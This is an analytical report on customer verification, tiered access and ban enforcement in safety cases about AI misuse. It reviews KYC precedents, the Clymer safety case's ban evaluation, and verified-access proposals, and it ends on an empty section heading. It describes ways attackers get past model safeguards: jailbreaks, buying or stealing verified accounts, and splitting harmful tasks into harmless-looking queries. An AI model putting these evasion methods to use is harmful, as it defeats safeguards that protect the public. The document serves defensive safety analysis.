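# Customer verification and tiered access in arguments that AI misuse risk is low

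## How customer verification enters an argument about misuse

Customer verification means checking who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before or during their use of a service. Banks call it "know your customer", or KYC. AI developers have adopted it because some of their models' capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair the software and people who break into it. Trusted-access programs, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, let approved customers use a model with fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. These programs are a form of tiered access, which means giving customers different capabilities, or different strengths of safeguard, depending on the checks they have passed.

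Developers also cite these checks when they argue that the risk of misuse is low. They accept that the dangerous capability exists, but argue either that only approved people can reach it or that people they have banned cannot easily come back. The strength of either argument depends on what the checks have to achieve.

### Safety cases and people who adapt

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil write them to satisfy regulators. A safety case makes a broad claim, for instance that offering a certain model to the public does not materially raise the risk of a serious cyberattack. Narrower claims, supported by evidence, are together meant to show that the broad claim is true. This structure lets a critic point to the exact step that looks weak. Clymer and colleagues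 have published an example for AI misuse in which identity checks help to enforce bans.

People who want to misuse a model adapt to its safeguards, unlike most engineering hazards. A valve that sticks once in ten thousand operations will not stick more often because somebody has read the test report. People seeking to misuse a model read the report or find out by trial what it contains, then drop what fails, repeat what works and tell each other about it. A failure rate that a developer measures on ordinary customers, or on last year's attackers, is therefore a poor guide to how well the same safeguard will work against someone who has studied it. The safety case has to cover the most effective strategy available to that person, including strategies that become attractive only once the safeguard is in place.

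Banking offers decades of experience with exactly this problem, and it is where the checks come from.

### From banks to computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, trace American know-your-customer rules for banks to the Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendment by the USA PATRIOT Act. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk they pose and examine the riskier ones more closely. For corporate customers, it must find the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company. It must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that member states put into their own law.

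Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

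Egan and Heim wanted the US government to extend the model to compute providers, chiefly the cloud companies that rent out chips for training and running AI models. American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips over the internet. A provider can also cut off a cloud customer at any moment, which gives regulators a form of control they lose once a chip has been exported.

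Under the proposal, checks would apply only above a threshold of total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at about the level used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of projects. Providers would verify the company and its beneficial owners, keep records, watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a government profile of high risk. Egan and Heim expected a version of structuring here too, with developers splitting one large project into pieces below the threshold. They suggested that providers share information to spot it, though antitrust law might limit how much competitors can tell each other.

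The scheme focused on who trains very large models, a narrower aim than in most later uses of the idea. Egan and Heim mostly did not address inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. They acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and would fall below any sensible threshold.

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a broader rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require American providers of rented servers and storage to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Bureau complained that attackers could carry out an operation and then quickly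 move to replacement infrastructure, and that they could rent through resellers who might not track identity at all.

Some respondents to an earlier consultation had told the Bureau that the rule would not work because malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby whose members would have borne some of the cost, called such requirements burdensome and "ineffective at reducing abuse" of rented infrastructure at scale. Neither the respondents nor the Chamber offered a measurement of how many attackers the checks would miss. But the objection that savvy actors will evade checks is a serious one for any safety case, and it recurs in some form wherever developers rely on verification.

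The proposal then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed it as not finalized in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as "processing consultation", dated 29 April 2024, the day the consultation closed. A draft bill, U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required the Commerce Department to impose customer checks on cloud companies.

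In November 2026 the Bureau turned to export law instead. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier of advanced chips now needs a license if it knows that the chips will give entities from China and certain other countries remote access to a large volume of computing power. Suppliers must ask foreign data centers whether they have such customers. This is a real change of position, because the Bureau had earlier advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule is still not a final version of the 2024 proposal. It depends on where a customer is based and who owns it, which are much easier to check than what the customer intends to do.

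### From computing power to models

Shortly before Egan and Heim proposed checking customers who rent chips, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) suggested in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that AI developers check the users of their models against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organizations under US trade restrictions. They also suggested that users who appear to misuse a model lose access to it. This only works if people reach the model through the developer's servers. Someone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without an account that the developer could check or close, and can often remove its protections. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

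They also worry that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They accept restrictions on capabilities when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Moving the checks from training to use changes the practical problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts customers who train models, who tend to be large and identifiable and to commit to long jobs, with the use of models, which arrives as a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by other software. A provider has time to ask why a company wants several months of computing, but a developer cannot question a customer about each of thousands of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore has to judge the account in advance and rely on automated monitoring to detect if that judgement was wrong.

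### Two jobs for the same check

Developers use verification for two quite different purposes, and a safety case that runs them together will look stronger than it is.

One purpose of customer verification is to make bans harder to evade. Suppose that everyone gets the same model behind the same safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers that make misuse harder. Classifiers are automated filters that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A user who keeps trying to get past these safeguards eventually loses the account. If opening a new account takes only an email address, that user can be back in a few minutes, but returning is harder if it takes a new identity.

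Suppose an attacker needs *T* hours of useful work from the model and can carry that work over from one account to the next. If the developer catches and bans each account after *d* hours on average, the attacker needs about *T*/*d* accounts. If getting each account takes an amount *c* of money, time and risk, the whole project takes *c* × *T*/*d*. With invented figures of 100 hours of work and a ban every two hours, the attacker needs 50 accounts. Verification raises *c*, and quicker detection lowers *d*. The argument still holds if the developer approves quite a few malicious customers, because each of them gets only about two hours of access, with the ordinary safeguards still in place.

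The other purpose of verification is to unlock a capability that the developer withholds from everyone else. An approved customer gets a model that refuses less, and the developer has agreed to allow requests that would have led to a ban on an ordinary account. A single false negative, meaning a malicious applicant whom the checks approve, can therefore be enough. The attacker may need only one account, because *T*/*d* falls to one if nobody notices the misuse.

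Deciding whether to unlock a capability for someone is also harder than enforcing a ban. To enforce a ban, the developer has to recognize a person it has already dealt with, and it hardly matters whether it knows the person's profession or even their name. To unlock a capability, it has to predict what a stranger will do, and the stranger may have a clean record because he has never been caught or has not done anything yet. An unlocked account is also worth more to a thief or a buyer than an ordinary one, so the check creates a reason to attack the accounts that have passed it.

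### Five claims behind an unlocked capability

The unlocking argument requires five claims to be true. Joanna, an invented applicant, works for a small penetration testing firm, which companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Cyber access programs exist for customers like her, but each of the five claims could still fail in her case.

1. *The identity is real and belongs to the applicant.* Joanna exists, she has a professional profile, and her firm is on the company register. The person filling in the application may be somebody else who has got hold of her details. The developer then approves Joanna's good reputation and hands the model to a stranger.

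2. *The customer will not misuse the capability.* This time it really is Joanna. She has fallen out with a former client and still remembers how its network fits together. Every document she submits is genuine, and a stricter look at her passport would not help.

3. *The account stays in approved hands.* Joanna is honest, but somebody steals her login, which is account takeover. Or she lets a friend at another firm use the account for a week, or starts charging people for it. Passing access on to people the developer has not checked is resale, whether or not money changes hands. The developer's record shows the same approved customer throughout.

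4. *No unchecked route leads to the same capability.* An attacker may never go near Joanna's account. Another developer may offer a similar model with looser checks, or the public version may give the same help to anyone who words the request cleverly. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case. *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that highly capable models of this kind make control at the cloud provider partly obsolete, because people can run them in too many places.

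5. *Misuse that still occurs is noticed and stopped in time.* Joanna asks the model to find a way into a hospital's server. If the hospital hired her, this is an ordinary working day. If it did not, it is a crime, and the requests could be word for word the same. A developer who works it out a week later can close the account, but the patients' records are already gone.

Monitoring can at least partly make up for mistakes in the first three claims. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the chances that an attacker gets through with a false identity, with a clean record of his own, or with somebody else's approved account, and let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the chances that monitoring then misses the misuse or catches it too late. For an attacker who tries each way once, the chance of harm through the program is at most *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + *p*₃*m*₃. If every *p* were 5% and every *m* were 50% (again, invented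 numbers), that would come to 7.5%. With twenty independent attackers at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. Real attackers would also look for the way in with the largest term in the sum and keep trying it.

This sum leaves out the unchecked route. If an equally capable model is free to download, checking Joanna protects the hospital very little. But the developer can reply that its program has added very little danger, since the attacker had the capability anyway. Both statements can be correct. The second supports a claim that the release adds little risk, but verification is not the reason the added risk is low.

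### Proofing, vetting and logging in

"Verified" can refer to at least three kinds of check, though people often use the word as if it settled every question about a user.

Identity proofing establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant, for example by comparing an identity document with a live photograph. It guards against a stranger applying in Joanna's name. It also gives a developer most of what it needs to enforce a ban, if the developer keeps a record of whom it has banned and people cannot easily obtain a second identity.

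Vetting is the judgement that an identified person or organization has a legitimate purpose and can be trusted with the capability. For Joanna, it might mean looking at her employer, her past work and her reasons for applying. This evidence is weaker than the evidence used in proofing, and much of it comes from the applicant. Egan and Heim found the same difficulty with computing power. A provider can collect statements about what a customer plans to do, but verifying them can be hard, partly because cloud companies use privacy as a selling point and some design their services so that they cannot see the customer's data. Continuous vetting repeats or updates the judgement after approval, using new evidence about the account and its use. Banks have long had to do all three. Their customer identification programs are proofing, their risk assessments and enhanced checks are vetting, and their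 monitoring of accounts is continuous vetting.

Login security, such as a password or a physical security key, has the narrower role of giving the developer some confidence that the person using an account today holds the same credentials as the person it approved last month. Requiring a key can stop a thief who has only a customer's password, but it can't stop a customer from handing over the key. Login security also can't correct a mistaken approval, and if the developer approved an impostor, it will help the impostor keep the account.

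## A published safety case that uses identity checks to enforce bans

Bans work best against harms that take many requests to a model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a Redwood Research blog post that preceded the safety case, illustrates this with bioterrorism, assuming that amateurs would need a model's help hundreds of times to build a biological weapon. For simplicity, suppose they need 100 requests and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the user before the work is finished 99.4% of the time. This monitoring is good enough, provided that one catch ends the project.

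The same figures look much worse if a banned user can open another account. He would lose about five accounts on average over 100 requests, but he would still get his answers. Redwood therefore wanted users of a model with biological knowledge to submit something like a passport, which would make it hard to get a second account and would let the authorities prosecute. Redwood concedes that such checks might not be possible for a general-purpose model, in which case the developer might be unable to ban people effectively.

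Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built this idea into a complete argument. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They give a method for estimating risk from the time it takes to get past an identity check, but the developer in their example is hypothetical and they give no measured time for any real check.

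### The claim and the novice

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards on, does not raise expected large-scale harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage, above a threshold set by the developer. Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have shown the model to be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is too weak to help anyone cause such harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), written at Google DeepMind, calls that argument an "inability" safety case and contrasts it with a "control" safety case, which depends on measures to stop misuse. The Clymer example is a control case.

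The safety case considers a "novice actor", or lone wolf, who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. A novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm is making a "misuse attempt". The calculation leaves out shorter efforts on the assumption that they would fail. The safety case excludes richer and more skilled attackers through a separate claim that the model can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. The evidence for this claim is expert assessment of capability tests.

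The developer has six safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on both requests and answers. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers against newly found jailbreaks. If suspicious requests keep coming from an account, the developer suspends it, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities.

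The identity check is meant to support the bans. A banned novice should have difficulty opening new accounts and should probably attract suspicion while trying. Clymer and colleagues give Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, as an example of such a check. A customer who passes it gets the same restricted model as everyone else.

### Two red teams

To measure the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to try to get past them. The testers try to make the model fulfil a set of harmful requests written by experts, and the developer plots how many requests each tester gets fulfilled against the hours spent. Bans make this measurement harder because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more erratic.

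Clymer and colleagues therefore split the test in two. In the "main evaluation", the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, without actually banning them, and adds hours to their score each time so they still have a reason to avoid notice. The number of hours comes from a "ban evaluation", in which a different red team tries to get past the identity checks. If that team needs six hours to obtain a working replacement account, each would-be ban in the main evaluation adds six hours to the testers' score.

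Splitting the test makes the results tidier and also lets a developer measure the strength of an identity check in hours, the unit used for everything else in the evaluation. The developer can then ask whether a stricter document check would add more delay than a better classifier.

If the developer overestimates the hours lost to bans, the safety case will exaggerate the protection. Claim C2.2.2 therefore states that the developer has estimated this time conservatively and accounted for it. Part of the evidence is that the ban evaluation uses competent and well-motivated testers, "for the same reasons" as the main evaluation. In the main evaluation, the developer hires people with a technical record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure that they hold no shares in the company. The pay and the absence of shares suit the ban evaluation reasonably well,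 but the technical record doesn't, because skill at jailbreaking a language model has little to do with skill at obtaining accounts under false pretences.

The rest of the evidence for C2.2.2 comes from experts, who adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods the testers aren't allowed to use. This adjustment matters a great deal because a law-abiding tester can't use a stolen identity or a hijacked account, and those may well be the easiest ways back in. The testers' hours therefore measure how long an honest person takes to get a second account, and the experts have to decide how much faster a criminal would be. Clymer and colleagues don't explain how the experts should reach that number, though they suggest that existing studies might already contain some of the information. A small team of testers would also struggle to measure a rare success precisely.

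The timing of the ban evaluation is also a problem. Clymer and colleagues write that it has to be done only once for a given set of identity checks, whereas the search for jailbreaks continues for as long as the model is offered. Testers can look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them on black markets, and the developer buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. The example includes no similar monitoring of account prices, which can fall a long way even if the identity checks stay the same.

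### From hours to risk

The next step is to turn delay into risk. Let *u*(*t*) be the chance that a novice who invests *t* hours succeeds with an unprotected version of the model, and let *s*(*t*) be the chance with the safeguards on. The novice makes *Q* harmful requests per hour with the unprotected model. *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, including the hours added for bans. Clymer and colleagues link these quantities, in slightly different notation, by the equation

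*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

for every number of requests *r*. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) hours longer and leave the novice exactly as likely to succeed. On this model, then, a safeguard does nothing to stop a person who is willing to put in the extra hours. It reduces harm only because some people give up before they get there.

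How many give up depends on their patience. Experts estimate the distribution of time that novices are willing to invest, written as a probability density *f*(*t*), along with the expected number of attempts per year, *a*, and the expected damage from a success, *D*. The annual risk with the safeguarded model is

*R*(safeguarded) = *aD* ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where the integral runs over all possible amounts of time. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist if it did not offer the model at all. That second risk has the same form, with *s*(*t*) replaced by *n*(*t*), the chance of success without the AI assistant. The difference is the "uplift", and it has to stay below the threshold.

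In at least one version of the paper, the formula for the risk without the assistant mistakenly uses *u*(*t*), the curve for the unprotected model. Under the paper's definitions, it should use *n*(*t*). As printed, the formula would make every safeguarded model look beneficial. The uplift could never be above zero, because safeguards can only slow a novice down compared with an unprotected model. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone reusing the formula should check it against the latest version.

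### What a replacement account costs

An invented example shows how much the ban evaluation matters. Suppose that a project takes 200 harmful requests and that a novice can make one an hour, so the project would take him 200 hours with an unprotected model. Finding jailbreaks adds 100 hours. The developer bans him once every ten requests, or 20 times in total. The bans add 400 hours if each replacement account takes 20 hours to get, but only 10 hours if each takes half an hour.

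Suppose also that ten novices make an attempt each year, that only those who complete all 200 requests can succeed, and that one in ten of those who complete them does. Half of the novices would spend 310 hours on the project, but only one in twenty would spend 700.

| Time per replacement account | Hours added by 20 bans | Total hours | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
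|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 400 | 700 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Half an hour | 10 | 310 | 50% | 0.5 |

The expected number of successes rises from one every twenty years to one every two years. If the developer's threshold were one every ten years, and the risk without AI were negligible, the same model with the same classifiers and training would pass in the top row and fail in the bottom row.

The bottom row becomes the realistic one if novices can buy accounts that someone else has already taken through the checks. They would then spend mostly money rather than time. At an invented price of $100 each, twenty accounts cost $2,000, and the novice may have nearly $30,000. Twenty accounts would use up that budget only if each cost about $1,500. The equation has no separate term for money, because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.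 A developer would have to convert the price into hours, perhaps by estimating how long a novice would work to earn it.

A seller can also supply many buyers, so a price drop reaches every novice who can find the seller and makes last year's ban evaluation wrong about all of them at once.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing that risk is heading above the threshold, if necessary by restricting access to the model. To test whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak, which works on practically any request and makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes about three months to cross the threshold, since novices need time to complete their attempts. A collapse in the price of accounts would be a milder shock, because the classifiers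 and trained refusals would still work. A month might well be enough, but it starts only when the developer notices the rising risk, and a ban evaluation carried out once before release won't help it do so.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which favors identity checks. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it doesn't account for people who never start because they fear arrest. Someone who has shown a genuine passport has good reason to fear it, and prosecution was one of Redwood's two reasons for wanting the check. The omission makes the estimate more cautious, as a safety case should be. It matters less for people who buy someone else's account, because they haven't shown their own passports.

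### When bans add little time

The $30,000 limit matters more for identity checks than for most other safeguards, because replacement accounts are one of the easier things to buy. Twenty accounts at $1,500 each would use up the novice's whole budget, but only 3% of the budget of a group with $1 million. The group could also hire someone who is better at avoiding detection. If the developer bans that person once in 100 requests instead of once in ten, even a very good identity check can't compensate, because there are only two bans, and at 20 hours per account they add just 40 hours.

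The number of bans also depends on how many requests a user needs to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. At one ban per ten requests, five requests would often lead to no ban. Redwood's post raises the possibility that between one and 30 really good answers could be dangerous in biology. It says that such use probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but that its argument might depend on this.

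Even a long project may produce few bans if each request looks harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and use a weaker, unrestricted model to combine the answers. On fifty multiple-choice biosecurity questions, GPT-5 got about 1% right when asked directly, largely because it refused, but the split version got 45% right and an improved version 51%. Guessing accounts for some of this. More importantly for bans, classifiers that examined one request at a time were much worse at detecting the split questions than ordinary jailbreaks.

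Brown and colleagues propose that developers judge a user's requests together over time, and they report promising results from such defenses. But the developer has to know which requests come from the same user. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account or identifier, and they acknowledge that attackers may try to get around this by using multiple accounts. Identity checks could therefore help by keeping one person's requests together, a benefit that the Clymer calculation doesn't include.

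This also exposes a gap in how the developer measures an attacker's effort. An attacker who spreads 200 requests over twenty accounts from the beginning may never do enough on any of them to earn a ban. If the main evaluation adds hours only for bans, it leaves out the time he spent getting the nineteen extra accounts past the identity check. The developer could fix this by adding hours for every account that a tester uses, banned or not.

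### Approved users fall outside the calculation

In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues mention another use for verification. A developer could serve dangerous capabilities to some authenticated groups, such as university virologists, after customer checks, and ban those who break the rules. They don't model this arrangement, and their ban evaluation can't simply be extended to cover it, because an approved customer has few safeguards to evade. In their equation, *E*(*r*) is then close to zero and *s*(*t*) is practically the same as *u*(*t*), so almost all the protection has to come from keeping malicious people out of the approved group.

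If *b* is the expected number of attempts per year by people who misuse approved accounts, the risk through those accounts is roughly

*bD* ∫ *u*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

before allowing for any monitoring that remains. To estimate *b*, a developer needs to know how often it approves the wrong person and how often somebody else gets hold of an approved account. The time it takes a banned user to return tells it neither. The curve and the distribution of effort would need new estimates too, because a malicious virologist is not a novice.

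*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests a simpler way to include safeguards, by multiplying the estimated harm by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. A 5% chance of access would cut the estimate by 95%. This suits a one-time approval decision better than a ban, because a banned user can keep trying. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, he has a 64% chance of getting in at least once in twenty tries. The same applies to rejected applicants who can freely reapply. The paper does not apply this method itself, because its risk models assume that attackers already have access.

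*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) raises a more general objection. The same answer can help a professional or an attacker, and the attacker can imitate a professional's request and history of use. The paper argues that when evidence about a user is this easy to copy, a developer can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access. The objection is weaker against ban enforcement than against unlocking the model based on what applicants write about themselves.

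### Later measurements and criticism

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later work from the research organization FAR.AI, covers real companies' models. For each model, it estimates a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, but it does not estimate the cost of getting a replacement account. Some defenses hold up well, while testers can defeat others quickly and cheaply, so an attacker blocked by one model could switch to a model with weaker defenses. In the invented example, bans added 400 hours, but a novice will not spend that time if they can jailbreak an equally capable model in 50 hours.

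*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would make such estimates comparable between companies. It proposes misuse thresholds in terms of expected harm, which separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it and account for the conditions of a model's release. This is close to the uplift calculation in the Clymer case. Under a shared threshold, one company could fall below it and another with a similar model above it because one assumed 20 hours per account and the other half an hour, so an auditor would have to examine how each arrived at its figure.

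*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the wider criticism that motivated reasoning may lead a company to find an argument for safety too easily. The paper also quotes Clymer as expecting most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one possible approach for developers to adapt. The estimated time needed to replace a banned account deserves particular suspicion because it rests partly on expert opinion about crimes that nobody is allowed to test, and a company that wants to release its model has an obvious reason to prefer a high estimate, such as 20 hours.

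## The proposal to give dual-use answers only to verified users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that models refuse sensitive questions by default and answer them only for users who have passed a check suited to the subject. It argues that legitimate users would gain capabilities "without sacrificing safety". This proposal uses verification to unlock capabilities, whereas the Clymer safety case uses it to enforce bans.

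### Structured access

The proposal builds on an older idea that Shevlane (2022) named and set out in *Structured Access*. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer that publishes the model gives away both. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot, so withholding part of the information did not separate good uses from bad ones.

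A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let customers use the tool without giving away the information. It can then set rules for use, monitor whether customers follow them, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Some controls can be procedural. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Shevlane also mentions "tiered access for different types of actors". His main early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could access. OpenAI reviewed sensitive applications case by case.

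One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a lot of power over who may do what with their models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release lets people use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. The first reply depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, found no binding verification regime for access to models, so for now companies still set the rules.

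### The same question from two people

Wybitul opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous and only claims to work on vaccines.

A developer that looks only at the conversation therefore has to treat a researcher and an attacker who ask the same question alike. Refusing fails the researcher, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, and answering helps the attacker, which he calls an under-refusal. Under-refusals also let an attacker split a harmful task into ordinary-looking questions, the method Brown and colleagues tested. Better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't solve this, because even a model that follows its rules perfectly has no way to verify who is asking.

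Wybitul proposes a four-step system that uses evidence from outside the chat, such as an identity document, a position at a research institution or a government certificate. This evidence is harder to fake than a user's claims in the chat.

1. *Sort the content.* Experts divide a field into categories by risk. Existing rules tend to cover whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break these down into separate pieces of knowledge, such as cultivation techniques or the operation of specialized equipment, and judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends.

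2. *Set a check for each category.* In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

3. *Classify the answer.* While the model writes, the system works out whether the answer belongs to a restricted category and whether the user has the credential for it.

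4. *Respond in proportion.* If the system is confident that the content is restricted, it refuses and tells the user which check would unlock the answer. If it is unsure, it can let the model answer but keep a fuller log and review the answer before the user sees it.

Wybitul writes that an attacker would then need "legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". This is true only to the extent that the third step works. A user who can disguise a virology answer so that the classifier misses it needs no credentials, and Wybitul acknowledges that classifiers are often less capable than the models they monitor, because developers want them to be fast.

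### What the checks would cost

Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. He names the payment company Stripe's identity service and ORCID, a registry of researchers, though he lists Stripe's price as starting at $2 in his references. The estimate applies only to moderate-risk categories and covers confirming users' identities, not vetting them. Wybitul expects such checks mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. He gives no price for obtaining or checking a biosafety certificate.

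To estimate the burden on users, Wybitul imagines a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. He estimates that it would affect about 0.85% of queries, based on one million conversations on the Free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude, grouped by topic. He counted topics containing fragments of words such as "virus", "genome", "protein" and "neuro", and excluded some false matches such as agriculture. This list covers much more than pathogens, so it probably overcounts. But the data leaves out companies that access the model through their own software, which may well include biotechnology firms. A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98%.

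Wybitul argues that developers would probably accept 0.85%, since one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses around 0.5% of queries. The average is low because most people never ask about biology, and the delay would mainly affect the researchers who ask about it every day.

### Testing one component

Wybitul calls his framework "only a high-level proposal", and he did not test it. He also suggests a new way to carry out the third step, which is to keep the model's virology knowledge in a separate module. Whenever the module switches on, an outside mechanism checks the user's authorization. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

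Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later tested a related design in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added small modules to a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. During training, a virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared part of the network only about half the time. The developer can then turn a module off for unapproved customers. Unlike in Wybitul's version, the developer chooses the modules in advance, so the system doesn't have to recognize virology questions as they arrive.

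In a model with 800 million parameters, turning off a subject's module reduced ability in that subject about as much as leaving the subject out of the training data, and had little effect on other subjects. With some further training on the subject, the model regained the ability about as slowly as a model that had never seen the subject learned it. The modules could be turned on or off in any combination, so one training run with four modules could give 16 versions of the model.

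The removal was incomplete. When half the training texts had no subject label, a model with its modules off still did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Some of that performance is probably general command of language. Filtering did worse under the same conditions, producing a model that matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through training. The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and they did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that some dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with useful knowledge to be separated from it. Because the experiments involved no customers, they provide evidence about withholding a capability but not about choosing who should have it.

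### Other versions of the proposal

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the application process in more detail. Customers would submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit dual-use experiments to a review board. The developer would ask for government identification and check lists of known terrorists and the applicant's past requests. After approving a customer, it would watch for requests that don't match the statement, sudden increases in use and changes in who owns the account. The paper describes this area as still emerging.

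The paper also gives two ways to enforce the result. The developer can offer the full model widely and check a user's permission only when they ask for a dual-use capability. The paper says that simple jailbreaking can't bypass this check, because the check is a separate layer on top of the model's trained refusals. But the check runs only when a request looks dual-use, so a well-disguised request would still get through. Alternatively, the developer can give most people a model that lacks the capability and let approved customers reach a different model through a secured connection. Redwood Research had proposed this for biology, with the biology model priced perhaps five times higher so that people would use it only when they needed it. Redwood doubted that this would work for hacking, because a generally useful model will probably be capable of cybercrime anyway.

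Proposals for cybersecurity tend to depend on filters. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes blocking most users from requesting things like proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a software flaw can be exploited. Authenticated researchers, such as those in programs that pay people to report flaws, could request them under closer logging. According to the paper, some developers will probably hesitate because of liability unless policymakers explicitly approve.

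In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose giving verified virologists dual-use access and revoking it if they try to get around the safeguards. They also suggest that developers keep safeguards on new anonymous accounts but remove them for enterprise customers. The second rule is much looser, because a company may have thousands of employees and a check on the company reveals little about any one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list validating customer information among the "wicked problems" of AI risk, meaning problems that have no clear test of success and need constant adjustment.

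*BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology questions for testing refusals, proposes a stricter policy. Developers would remove the most restricted category from the training data and refuse it to practically everyone, verified or not. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a less restricted category, except for its content on certain high-consequence pathogens. According to the paper, nobody has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

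### Whether unlocking reduces safety

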